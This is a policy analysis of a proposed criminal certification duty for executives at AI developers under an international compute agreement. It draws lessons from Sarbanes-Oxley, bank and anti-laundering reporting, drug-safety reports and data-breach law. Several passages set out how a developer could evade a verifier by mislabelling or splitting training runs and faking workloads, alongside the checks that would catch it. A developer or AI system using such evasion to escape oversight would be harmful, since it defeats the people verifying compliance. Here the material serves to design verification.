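Company directors do not sign the section 906 statement, but the same law gave them more work and, many thought, more risk. They are also easier to study because far more of them change jobs. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2008) examined more than 8,000 public companies, and smaller samples in more detail. Median pay per director, adjusted for inflation, rose 51 per cent, from about $74,500 in 2001 to $112,700 in 2004, compared with 30 per cent over the previous three years and 24 per cent for chief executives over the same period.

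The extra $38,000 a year gives a rough upper limit on the risk directors thought they had taken on. If a charge or a ruinous lawsuit would cost a director $50 million, $38,000 corresponds to annual odds of about 1 in 1,300. At $10 million, the odds are about 1 in 260. The true odds must be lower, because part of the money paid for longer hours. Audit committees, the directors who oversee the accounts, met more than twice as often after the law. Rising share prices also explain part of the increase. Relative to company value, director pay grew by 27 per cent in the three years before the law and 24 per cent in the three years after.

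Directors' and officers' insurance became much more expensive. Among 27 companies incorporated in New York, the one state that requires disclosure, the median premium rose from $143,000 in 2001 to $360,000 in 2004. Among twelve S&P 500 companies that disclosed their premiums, the median rose from $826,000 to $3 million. An industry index based on a wider survey rose by only 55 per cent. Linck and colleagues caution that they couldn't see the terms of the policies, so companies may have been buying more cover. Premiums also track shareholders' lawsuits more closely than prosecutions. In January 2005, directors of Enron and WorldCom paid over $20 million of their own money to settle such suits. A certification duty for AI developers would not add shareholder suits of that kind unless it was written to allow them, so these figures probably overstate how much the ten signers' insurance would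 rise.

Companies filled their board seats, but with different people. Executives with full-time jobs elsewhere fell from 50.8 per cent of directors in 2001 to 42.2 per cent in 2004. Retired people rose from 24.4 to 27.1 per cent, people from finance from 10.5 to 12.9 per cent, and lawyers and consultants from 5.6 to 8.9 per cent. Boards also grew. The law accounts for only part of the shift, because busy executives had been leaving boards since at least 1998 and new stock-exchange rules on independence also changed whom companies wanted.

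These figures show people with more time, and perhaps less to lose, replacing others. A retired executive past seventy has no career left to ruin, so they will ask for less money to sign, and the threat of prosecution may weigh less on them. The figures don't support the critics' fear that the signing will fall to those least troubled by a lie, since lawyers and financial experts would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted a careless signature.

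### How often prosecutors used section 906

Prosecutors seem to have seldom charged anyone with false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley, although nobody has published a full count. The Department of Justice's *President's Corporate Fraud Task Force Marks Five Years of Ensuring Corporate Integrity* (2007) reports 1,236 corporate fraud convictions since July 2002, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. It says prosecutors had charged more than 50 defendants under section 1348, a securities fraud offence that Sarbanes-Oxley also created, but it doesn't say how many defendants they had charged with false certification. It credits the certification offence with an "enormous deterrent effect" but offers no evidence for this.

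These totals give a ceiling on the risk. The broadest sample in Linck and colleagues contains about 3,600 public companies a year from 2002 to 2005, or about 7,200 signers. The 267 convicted chiefs and presidents come to 53 a year, or roughly 1 in 135 signers. For finance chiefs alone, the figure is about 1 in 340. Both figures overstate the risk of signing. The convictions include insider trading, frauds from before 2002, and probably some presidents of private companies, while the sample leaves out banks and utilities, whose officers also sign. The convictions also leave out acquitted defendants, but only a very large number of them would change the estimate much. For an honest signer, a risk of 1 in 1,000 is much more plausible than 1 in 50.

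A prosecutor who can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false can usually prove fraud as well, so a false certification charge adds little. Akin Gump's *Department of Justice has a big new stick* (2007) made a similar point about section 1348, that prosecutors may have seen no reason to risk an untested law when the old ones already allowed 20 years in prison. The SEC has acted on false certifications without using the criminal courts. For instance, it brought cases against the top executives of two small companies, which Compliance Week's *SEC brings new actions for certification violations* describes as little noticed.

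Prosecutors in the HealthSouth case said the company had recorded up to $2.7 billion of fake revenue. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and two of them, Weston Smith and William Owens, admitted false certification among other charges. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, said he had signed what his subordinates gave him and knew nothing of the fraud.

Before the trial, Scrushy's lawyers argued that section 906 was too vague to enforce because it did not say what state of mind made a signature criminal. Judge Karon Bowdre rejected this in November 2004. She held that phrases such as "fairly presents, in all material respects" and "willfully certifies" were clear enough to tell people what the law required, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Compliance Hotline*. Only one of the three certification counts was still in the case by June 2005, when Scrushy was acquitted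 on all 36 remaining counts.

Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* did not blame the certification offence for Scrushy's acquittal. One pointed to a 37-page verdict form in which the charges "all kind of blended together". Another said that a jury convinced of Scrushy's knowledge would have convicted him of false certification as a matter of course. The acquittal is therefore poor evidence that the offence can't work. It could reassure executives somewhat, but the prosecution could also alarm them, because Scrushy spent about nineteen months under indictment, five of them on trial, before a jury cleared him.

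### British bankers and South Korean chief executives

In Britain, the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 put personal duties on senior bankers from March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of their responsibilities. The Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail, if the manager knew of the risk and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior managers do not sign a yearly certificate, so the comparison covers only personal liability.

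British newspapers reported in October 2014 that one director of HSBC's British subsidiary had resigned over the coming offence of causing a bank to fail, and that another meant to follow. The Act would also have held managers responsible for a breach in their area unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. After complaints from the industry, the government dropped that reversal of the burden of proof before it took effect. Banks have gone on filling the posts. No one is known to have been prosecuted for the offence, and regulators have relied on fines. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. Banks' recent complaints have been largely about slow approvals and paperwork.

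South Korea went further with its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, which allows courts to imprison the head of a business for a year or more if a worker dies and the business had neglected its safety duties. In 2023 a court imposed the first prison sentence under the act, one year, on the head of a steel company. In 2025 a trial court sentenced the head of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years after a fire that killed 23 people. Most of the managers convicted so far have run small or medium-sized firms.

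Chief executives did not resign in large numbers, but many big companies appointed a chief safety officer around the time the law took effect. The statute covers whoever runs the business or an equivalent person in charge of safety, and critics saw the new posts as a way to shift liability to someone else. The labour ministry advised that an appointment alone would not release the chief executive from liability, which depended on who had the final say over safety budgets and staff. After a quarry collapse killed three workers in 2022, prosecutors charged the chairman of the Sampyo group, arguing that he was really in charge, which his defence disputed.

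Companies had a motive to appoint the new safety chiefs even if the chiefs had no real power and made workplaces no safer, though some no doubt did have power and did make them safer. An AI developer would have the same motive. A duty that lets a company choose any "senior officer" encourages it to hire a signer who has no control over the chips. SB 1047 was better on this point because it required the signer to be the chief technology officer or someone more senior. A drafter could also require that the signer have the power to stop a training run and read its logs.

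### Whether a refusal tells the verifier anything

Supporters of the duty reply that an executive's refusal to sign shows the verifier where to look. The 2002 order fits this view quite well. WorldCom, Adelphia, Dynegy and Qwest were among the companies that did not certify, and the Department of Justice's list for 2007 includes convictions of former executives at all four. Having to swear may also have prompted some companies to correct their figures. Griffin cites a survey that counted 185 corrections to published accounts in the last months of 2002, compared with 113 and 122 in the same period of the two previous years. But new auditors and public anger after Enron would also have pushed companies to make corrections.

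But almost everyone already knew about those four. WorldCom and Adelphia were bankrupt before the deadline, and a separate study by Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found nothing unusual in share prices when companies filed their certificates or failed to. They concluded that the exercise either didn't matter to investors or was what they had expected. Griffin and Lont disagreed. They measured the size of price movements in either direction and found that those on 14 August averaged 2.55 per cent, against 1.48 per cent on comparable days in earlier years. That suggests that investors took the oath seriously, but it doesn't show that a refusal exposed a fraud nobody had suspected. Executives at HealthSouth, where the fraud was still secret, signed. CNN/Money reported that William Lerach, who was suing Enron for its shareholders, had predicted that crooked executives would "cross their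 fingers, sign, and pray for the best".

The value of a refusal as evidence also depends on how often honest signers refuse. Suppose that one of the ten developers in the worked case is hiding a run, and that its signer would refuse half the time. If honest signers refuse 2 per cent of the time, a developer whose signer refuses has about a 74 per cent chance of being the guilty one. If fear of prosecution makes 20 per cent of honest signers refuse, that chance drops to about 22 per cent. A narrow offence frightens fewer honest signers, so a refusal is better grounds for an investigation.

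Punishing executives who refuse to sign also makes their refusals less informative. The SEC let officers explain why they couldn't swear to their companies' filings, and TruServe's explanation about its inventory records was the kind of information a regulator would want. An executive who faces prosecution for not signing will either sign or have a lawyer write the explanation. An agreement would work better if it let signers refuse with written reasons, had the verifier examine the runs in question, and barred the company from dismissing signers for refusing. If a signer resigns shortly before a certification and a successor signs it, the verifier should interview the one who resigned.

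### How AI developers differ

American companies could recruit finance chiefs from thousands of other companies, all working under decades-old accounting rules. The worked case, by contrast, has only ten developers, few people understand their computing well enough to vouch for it, and the counting rules would be new. At the 2002 rate of about 2 per cent, there is roughly a 1 in 5 chance that at least one of the ten will fail to certify in a given year. With so few developers, even one missing certificate is a diplomatic problem, especially if the developer is a party's national champion.

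Wealth changes the calculation more than scarcity does. A founder whose stake is worth billions would lose far more than $50 million from a conviction, and a pay rise would make almost no difference to them. The costs in the table below are invented, and the middle column uses the upper bound from the American conviction figures.

| Signer | Cost of a charge | Yearly price at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 135 | At 1 in 50 |
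|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired executive | $10 million | $10,000 | $74,000 | $200,000 |
| Salaried executive | $50 million | $50,000 | $370,000 | $1 million |
| Founder with a large stake | $1 billion | $1 million | $7.4 million | $20 million |

Given the figures in the table, a founder will want somebody else to sign. Even on the most pessimistic estimate of the risk, the developer can pay a retired executive $200,000 to do it and save the founder $20 million. Companies in South Korea responded this way, and it's more likely than an open refusal. Founders do have a reason to sign themselves, since they control the company and can insist on the checks that make signing safe, but an agreement shouldn't depend on that reason persuading them.

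A technical chief who dislikes the duty can join another laboratory within weeks, and so can the team leaders who would write the sub-certifications. Moving to the same job at another developer in a party would not free the technical chief from the duty, since that developer needs a signer too, but moving to a post one level down, a university or a non-party would. Because engineers with other job offers have less reason to sign something false, this mobility also makes it harder for a dishonest developer to hold a conspiracy together the way HealthSouth did.

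Under the narrow clause, all ten developers in the worked case would most likely find a signer in the first year, after perhaps one or two resignations and much negotiation over contracts and insurance. Under the broad clause, which makes an honest mistake a crime, a chance of 1 in 50 would become a plausible estimate, and several of the ten might have to hire someone just to sign. Either way, the agreement needs a rule for a developer with no signer. The rule could allow 60 days to name one and let runs already under way continue under closer inspection, so that a single resignation would not halt a laboratory or free it from the duty.

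## Estimating how many declarations the verifier will receive

The fear is that the verifier will receive too many declarations, because a signer can go to prison over a missing one, while a needless one costs the developer very little. Banks have had the same incentive to over-report for decades, since regulators fine them for failing to report suspicious customers but almost never for reporting innocent ones.

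### Why a higher fine can leave a regulator knowing less

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models the problem with one bank, one money transfer and one government. The bank can pay to examine the transfer and get a high or low signal of whether it is money laundering. The signal is usually right but never conclusive. The bank then files a report or stays silent. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If it prosecutes the transfer as laundering and the bank did not report it, the bank pays a fine. A bank that reports a legal transfer pays only the cost of filing.

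In this model the government can punish a bank only for failing to report a transfer that later turns out to be criminal. It can't punish bad judgement directly, because a short form can't hold everything the bank's staff know about a customer, and nobody can reconstruct years later how suspicious a transfer looked on the day.

If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't examine the transfer. If it is moderate, the bank examines the transfer and reports only a high signal, so the government knows where to look. As the fine keeps rising, the bank also starts to report low-signal transfers, because even these have a small chance of being laundering. Reporting every transfer is as useless for choosing targets as reporting none. The expected number of prosecutions falls back to its level without fines, although the bank now pays to examine and report everything. Takáts calls this rise and fall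 an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases.

A fine that produces the useful middle result doesn't always exist. Takáts shows that it exists only if

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

where m is the cost of examining a transfer, c is the cost of filing a report, α is the probability that the transfer is laundering, and δ is the probability that the signal is right. In the worked case, m becomes the cost of counting a run's operations properly. Each developer has 66 runs a year above 10^25 operations and six of them are reportable, so α is 9 per cent. If the engineers' count puts a run on the right side of the limit 95 per cent of the time, a workable penalty exists as long as counting costs no more than about 16 times as much as filing. If the count is right only 80 per cent of the time, that ratio drops below 3. A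 good counting method therefore gives a drafter more room. A quick online form takes room away, because it makes filing cheaper.

Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A government that cares more about a crime investigates it more, so a bank is more likely to be fined and fears the same fine more. Legislators tend to raise penalties instead, as Congress did for banks after the attacks of September 2001. A legislature alarmed about AI would probably be tempted to do the same to signers.

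One difference between the certification duty and Takáts's model makes flooding more likely. In the model, the bank pays both the fine and the cost of filing, so it has to weigh them against each other. Under the certification duty, the signer personally risks prison, while the developer pays for the paperwork.

### What a nervous signer would file

Suppose the engineers' counts are right 95 per cent of the time. A developer with six reportable runs then has about a 26 per cent chance each year of wrongly leaving out at least one. If the engineers count a run as below the limit, the chance that it was really above is only about 0.5 per cent.

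That small chance is enough to produce a flood of declarations under the broad clause. Suppose a criminal charge would cost a signer $50 million, and prosecutors charge one such omission in ten under that clause. Leaving out a single near-limit run then has an expected cost of about $25,000, so if a declaration takes $2,000 of staff time, the signer will insist on filing it. Under the narrow clause, where an honest omission is no crime, the chance of a charge might be 1 in 1,000. The expected cost is then $250, and the declaration isn't worth filing.

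These odds are invented, but they explain why the number of declarations could jump instead of creeping up. A signer who has no way to tell one near-limit run from another will treat them alike, so once it pays to declare one of them it pays to declare all 60. Across the ten developers, that is the jump from 60 declarations to 660:

| What the signers file | Declarations a year | Share that are reportable | Reportable runs among 200 random examinations |
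|---|---|---|---|
| Required declarations only | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Near-limit runs as well | 660 | 9% | about 18 |
| Every run | 10,660 | 0.6% | about 1 |

The last column assumes that the verifier picks declarations at random, which is too pessimistic. In Takáts's model, the government sees only whether a report exists, but an AI declaration states the number of operations, so a verifier can sort by it. If developers report honestly, the verifier can examine the 60 runs above the limit first and use its remaining 140 examinations on the 600 runs near the limit, covering nearly one in four of them.

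Sorting works only if signers state their best estimates, and frightened signers have a reason to round up. A developer whose engineers counted 9 × 10^25 operations might declare "up to 1.2 × 10^26" in case they missed a stage. If every signer does this, runs just under the limit will be sorted to the top along with the reportable ones. Italian banks seem to overstate risk in a similar way. They must rate the risk of each suspicious transaction they report, and the country's Financial Intelligence Unit then rates it again. In the data used in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), banks rated about 65 per cent of their reports high-risk, while the unit rated about 50 per cent high-risk.

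More funding could also solve part of the problem. If an examination costs $50,000, examining all 660 declarations would cost an extra $23 million a year, which is small compared with the $500 million of chips used for a single reportable run. Examining all 10,660 would cost over $500 million extra, and no verifier could hire enough people who understand training code to do it.

### Suspicious-activity reports

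American banks and other financial firms filed 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2024, or 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). They also filed 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects both, received 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) uses a different count, by calendar year, and gives 4.1 million for 2025, up 8 per cent from 2024.

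Those totals don't show how many of the reports were needless. Takáts tried to find out from earlier data. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines on these institutions rose steeply. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were coming to believe they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the activity was suspicious. This evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001, and Takáts concedes that the evidence is scattered.

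Tax investigators take a more favourable view of the large volume of reports. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that in nearly 80 per cent of criminal investigations at the IRS, the US tax agency, the main subject appeared in suspicious-activity reports. The IRS also takes part in teams across 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to choose which reports to pursue. But a suspect's appearance in a report doesn't mean that the report started the case. With more than four million new reports a year, many suspects will be in the database anyway. Investigators can also search old reports whenever a name comes up, which suits financial crime because cases take years, but an AI verifier would often need to find a dangerous run while it was still going on.

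Two Italian studies reach opposite conclusions about whether pressure lowers the quality of reports. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, studied 2009 to 2012, after Italy stopped relying on standard criteria and told banks to judge the risk of each transaction themselves. The reform was meant to cut needless reports, but they conclude that it probably increased them, in exchange for better deterrence. Part of that conclusion depends on their model, because nobody can directly observe the laundering that banks failed to report.

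Gara and colleagues studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which inspectors visited 325. They compared inspected banks with similar uninspected ones before and after each visit. An inspection raised the number of reports by about 18 per cent, and the effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, such as a reprimand or a fine. Reports that the Financial Intelligence Unit rated as high-risk also rose, which the crying-wolf model would not predict. The inspectors did not choose banks at random, so the comparison depends on how well the matching worked.

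The findings are compatible if Italian banks were still on the rising part of Takáts's curve in 2012, when some extra pressure increased the number of useful reports as well as the total. The studies also measure different things, since one follows a rule change that applied to everyone and the other follows individual inspections. The Italian results give drafters a reason not to assume that all pressure on developers will produce noise, but a reprimand to a bank is a much milder threat than prison for a signer.

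### Drug trials, data breaches and export licences

Drug trials offer a better measure of waste, because the regulator audited a sample. A company testing a drug must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days about any harm to a patient that is serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug, or within seven days if the patient died. The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 of these urgent reports a year between 2006 and 2014 (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). FDA staff drew 160 reports at random from 2015 and judged 86 per cent of them uninformative. Only 38 met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that doctors would have expected given the patients' illness, which left 22 useful reports.

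At that rate the office would have received about 15,000 useless reports a year. Only 14 per cent of reports were useful, which is not far from the 9 per cent of declarations that would be reportable if signers in the worked case declared every near-limit run.

The FDA had already tried to fix this. In 2010 it issued a rule that clarified when companies should suspect the drug and told them to look at common events in bulk instead of reporting them one at a time. The number of urgent reports to the cancer office rose slightly afterwards. The FDA officials blamed differences between countries' rules, the companies' fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for reporting events in bulk. Fear of liability was only part of the explanation, so narrowing the crime would probably not remove every defensive declaration. A company that runs one trial in twenty countries has good reason to follow the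 strictest rule everywhere, and developers would do the same if each party wrote its own counting rules.

European data-protection law produced a rush of filings as soon as it took effect in May 2018. An organisation must tell its regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The fine for failing to do so can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In roughly the first year, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 breach reports, compared with about 3,300 the year before. Fewer than one in five of the cases it closed required the organisation to do anything more. By September 2018 a deputy commissioner was complaining of over-reporting, and said that around a third of the 500 or so weekly calls to the breach line concerned incidents below the threshold.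 These calls are better evidence of needless filing than the total number of reports, because much of the increase was the law's intended effect on British organisations, most of which had no earlier duty to report.

Export controls push companies in the same direction, since exporting without a required licence can be a crime and applying for an unnecessary one is not. Needless applications are hard to count from official totals because the US Commerce Department returns applications without a decision both when they are incomplete and when the exporter needed no licence. In January 2024 the department invited companies that voluntarily disclose their own violations to bundle minor or technical ones into one submission each quarter, which suggests that minor filings were taking up time. The equivalent in the worked case is a near-limit run that nobody thinks is dangerous, and it would be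 sensible for the verifier to receive those declarations in quarterly bundles too.

### A signed list and an unsigned register

The most promising remedy is a separate register for runs near the limit. The signer would certify only the list of reportable runs, and the developer would enter every near-limit run in the register, in a standard form that nobody signs under threat of prison. An honest entry should also protect the signer if the count later proves wrong, so that a nervous signer has no reason to move a borderline run to the signed list. Takáts proposes something similar for banks, a "safe harbour" that would exempt a bank with a good reporting record from fines for a period.

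Italian banks already report transactions in two tiers. They filed 112,674 reports on suspicious transactions in 2012 and 2013. They also sent monthly anonymous totals of all transactions of €15,000 or more, grouped by branch, transaction type and customer's line of business. Those totals came to 196.4 million records, covering 591 million transactions. No staff could read them one by one, but a computer can search them for a branch with an unusual amount of cash. American export controls work similarly for many encryption products. Since 2010, manufacturers have been able to classify these products themselves and send the government a yearly list.

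With the narrow clause and a register, the signed list would probably contain about 90 declarations a year. If the engineers are right 95 per cent of the time, they will miss about three of the 60 reportable runs and wrongly list about 30 of the 600 near-limit runs. The verifier could examine all the declarations and still have about 110 examinations left for the register.

A dishonest developer could hide a run of 3 × 10^26 operations by entering it in the register as one of 9 × 10^25, among about 600 entries. If the verifier examined 110 entries at random, it would have roughly an 18 per cent chance of picking that one. The developer could also split the run, as money launderers split large deposits to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. It could train a model for a while, save its parameters, and enter the next stage as a new experiment. Four stages of 7.5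 × 10^25 operations would then appear in the register as four separate near-limit runs. The register should therefore record which saved parameters each run started from, so that a program can link the stages and add up their operations.

The register doesn't weaken the criminal offence. Under the narrow clause, the signer certifies that the signed list contains every reportable run, so a signer who knows that a reportable run is in the register instead has signed a false list. Discovery is less likely with the register than with a verifier that examines every near-limit run, but more likely than with no record of near-limit runs.

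The main drawback is that a register showing what ten developers trained, in what order and from which earlier model would be an attractive target for spies and rival developers. Italy's bulk records are anonymous, but anonymity would offer little protection with only ten developers. The verifier might have to keep each register on the developer's own premises and read it there, which would make it harder to compare developers.

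### Fees and warnings

Takáts also argues for charging banks a fee for each report. Every needless report makes the others less useful, and a fee makes the bank pay for that. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so that the fee changes behaviour without taxing the industry.

Fees would work less well on signers. Under the broad clause, declaring a near-limit run gives a signer safety worth about $25,000, so a fee would have to exceed about $23,000 to outweigh that. The developer would pay it, at a total of about $1.4 million a year for all 60 near-limit runs. A company that owns $500 million of chips might well pay this to reassure its signer. Making the signer pay personally would give people another reason to refuse the job. A fee on declarations that state a number below the limit would also encourage signers to state a number above it.

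A flat fee also discourages declarations the verifier wants. An engineer who is honestly unsure whether a run came to 0.98 or 1.02 × 10^26 operations should declare it. A warning suits such cases better because it can take the circumstances into account. The verifier could tell each developer every year which of its declarations were unnecessary and why. That is practical with ten developers and would be much harder with thousands of banks, although even there the ten largest filers sent about 45 per cent of suspicious-activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. Warnings take up examiners' time, since somebody has to read a declaration before calling it unnecessary.

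Reducing the punishment, which Takáts also recommends, addresses the cause more directly, and American regulators have begun to move that way. In April 2026 FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The Federal Reserve's version would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The FinCEN proposal leaves the suspicious-activity reports themselves unchanged, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). It is too early to tell whether banks will file fewer reports.

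### Clear exclusions

An agreement could list the kinds of run that developers need not declare. *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports* (Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar list for lung-cancer trials. Nine recent trials with more than 3,000 patients had produced over 550 different kinds of serious event. Starting from these, specialists drew up a short list of events that lung-cancer patients suffer whether or not they take the drug, such as pneumonia, weight loss and blood clots. Instead of reporting each case, companies would periodically compare the rates in treated and untreated patients, and report only if the drug group did worse.

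The group worried that needless reports endanger patients, because many reports of ordinary pneumonia can hide the one that matters. However, its list was voluntary, and regulators outside the United States had not adopted the FDA's approach to anticipated events, so companies running worldwide trials could not rely on it everywhere.

Parties to an AI agreement could avoid that problem by putting one list of exclusions in the treaty. Good candidates include reruns of a registered run to check its results and ordinary use of a finished model to answer customers. But developers could mislabel other work to fit an exclusion. For example, a developer could describe training as customer service, and the chips would be just as busy either way. Checking in bulk would help here. Each quarter, developers could report the total operations they use for each excluded category, and an unexplained jump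 in one category would justify a visit. Someone would have to update the list as training methods change, and the parties would have to agree on each change.

### Sorting by machine

For years drug companies sent the FDA their trial safety reports as PDF files, which the agency called "inefficient and labor intensive", according to Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*. Since 1 April 2026 the FDA has required commercial sponsors that transmit these reports directly from their own databases to use a standard format that software can sort and search. It's too early to know whether this has made useful reports easier to find. The format doesn't reduce the number of reports companies send, and it could increase that number by making filing cheaper, as Takáts's condition predicts.

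The 10,660 declarations in the worked case are few by comparison, and a program could read them in seconds if they arrived as structured data instead of prose. It could check each run's stated operations against its number of chips and days, and flag runs that used the same saved parameters or ended just below the limit. The Italian Financial Intelligence Unit similarly combines an algorithm with analysts' judgement when it rates reports.

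Developers would have to convert their logs to the format, which is a one-off job for a competent engineering team. The more serious limit is that a program can check only what the developer wrote. A careful liar would submit consistent numbers, and if the tests became known, any developer could run them on its own entries before filing.

### Checks that don't depend on filings

The verifier can also compare declarations with what the chips did. Baker and colleagues describe an approach with two tests. Inspectors rerun part of a declared computation on chips that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same result. They also add up all declared uses and compare the total with an estimate of the data centre's work, based on power use and similar measurements.

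Adding up the chip time would catch a developer who disguises a run of 3 × 10^26 operations. On 16,000 chips, that run takes about 219 days. An entry of 9 × 10^25 operations accounts for about 66 of them, so the developer would have to explain what the chips did for the other 153. It could declare a false customer workload to fill the gap, but inspectors might ask to rerun that too. The test does not depend on how many declarations arrive, because the verifier checks data centres instead of forms.

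*Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give an international agency continuous access of this kind. It allows inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work at the agency's own facility. If the agency judged that its methods couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

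These checks cost far more than a register. Baker and colleagues expect the sensor approach to need separate trusted clusters for the reruns, and they list unsolved problems such as detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. Some versions of the devices that tap the traffic between chips would need redesigned hardware. Inspectors would also come close to code, data and models that developers guard. Until the technology is ready, the verifier could roughly check the total by comparing a data centre's electricity bills with its entries in the register. The bills can't distinguish training from ordinary use, but they can show that 16,000 chips were busy for months that the developer left blank.

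## Estimating how much research is slowed

Suppose an engineer at one of the ten developers has designed a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and waits three weeks to start it. The verifier spends one week reading the declaration, the developer's staff spend another collecting sub-certifications, and the legal department spends the third checking whether the engineers have missed a stage. The verifier's week results from the agreement's limit, because the developer would have to submit the declaration even if nobody had to sign it. The other two weeks are side effects of the certification duty, one caused by paperwork and the other by fear of prosecution.

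The right way to estimate how much a certification duty slows research is to compare an agreement with signed declarations to the same agreement with unsigned ones. Critics often attribute all three weeks of delay to the duty. But if a treaty bans the largest runs or makes developers wait for inspectors' approval, those rules slow research on purpose, and removing the signature would not speed it up.

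Paperwork is fairly easy to measure in staff hours. Caution is harder to measure because teams rarely record the experiments their leaders decide against, so researchers have looked for it by comparing what companies or scientists produced before and after a law.

### Investment after Sarbanes-Oxley

Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking*, compared American public companies with British and Canadian ones that had no US listing, using data from 1994 to 2006. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American companies spent less on capital projects and on research and development (R&D) than the foreign ones. They also held more cash, and their share returns became less volatile. These changes were larger at big companies and at those that had spent heavily on R&D, and leading AI developers fit both descriptions. Bargeron and colleagues acknowledge that another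 cause specific to the United States could explain the pattern, though they know of none. *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, a published discussion of the paper, calls the analysis careful but advises caution because the question is hard to answer.

Certification duties might slow research by changing executives' pay. *Corporate Governance Reform and Executive Incentives* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2013) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, chief executives' pay depended less on the share price and gave them less reason to take risks. Companies also cut R&D, capital spending and acquisitions by more than the changes in pay would predict. Cohen and colleagues attribute the rest partly to the greater personal consequences executives faced for risky activities. Criminal liability for a signed certification would be one such consequence.

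Albuquerque and Zhu, in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, re-examined the comparison with British and Canadian companies and found that the decline in American investment began in 1999, four years before the law took effect. That timing suggests companies were reacting to something other than the law, and the technology bubble burst soon after the decline began.

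A further test used only American companies. Section 404, which requires companies to have their financial controls assessed and audited, took effect in 2004 for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth more than $75 million in 2002. Companies that stayed below that line did not have to comply until the end of 2007. Nobody knew in 2002 where regulators would draw the line, so companies could not have arranged to fall just under it. Among 455 small companies close to the line, those that had to comply raised total investment more than the exempt ones did between 2002 and 2005. The complying companies also got larger bank loans with less collateral, perhaps because lenders trusted their accounts more.

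Gao and Zhang used the same exemption in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (2018) and found the opposite kind of effect. Companies that had to comply with Section 404 produced fewer patents than exempt companies, and other patents cited theirs less often. The drop was larger at companies that were short of money or faced a high risk of litigation.

### Why the studies disagree

The two Section 404 studies measure different things, so their results can both be right. A company can spend as much on R&D as before and get fewer patents from it, for example because its managers choose safer projects or its engineers lose time to paperwork. If both results are right, a drafter can't judge the effect on AI research by checking whether developers still buy chips, because developers could use just as many chips for less ambitious experiments.

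Researchers also disagree about which companies suffer most. Albuquerque and Zhu argue that small companies bear the heaviest burden relative to their size, so if even they did not cut investment, larger ones probably didn't either. Bargeron and colleagues found the larger change at large companies, and attribute it to the difficulty of controlling a complex business that depends on specialised knowledge. AI developers are complex in this way, so the reassuring result from small companies may not carry over to them. But companies with heavy R&D spending were also among the most exposed to the technology crash, which makes the comparison with foreign companies weakest for the kind of company most relevant here.

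For a certification duty, the most important difference is whether the companies in the comparison group also had to sign:

| Study | Comparison | Did the comparison group owe the criminal signature? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargeron and colleagues | American companies with British and Canadian ones | No | Investment fell |
| Cohen and colleagues | Companies before and after the law | No | Investment fell by more than pay explains |
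| Albuquerque and Zhu | Small American companies on either side of the $75 million line | Yes | No fall in investment |
| Gao and Zhang | American companies with and without the Section 404 exemption | Yes | Fewer patents and citations |

Since exempt companies still sign, the two studies that use the exemption do not directly measure the effect of signing. Gao and Zhang's study found fewer patents because of the work of assessing and auditing controls, and the steady investment in Albuquerque and Zhu's study does not show that signing under threat of criminal penalties is harmless. The other two studies measure the effect of signing together with everything else that changed after 2002. If Cohen and colleagues did not account for some other cause of lower investment, its effect would be mistaken for an effect of executives' fear.

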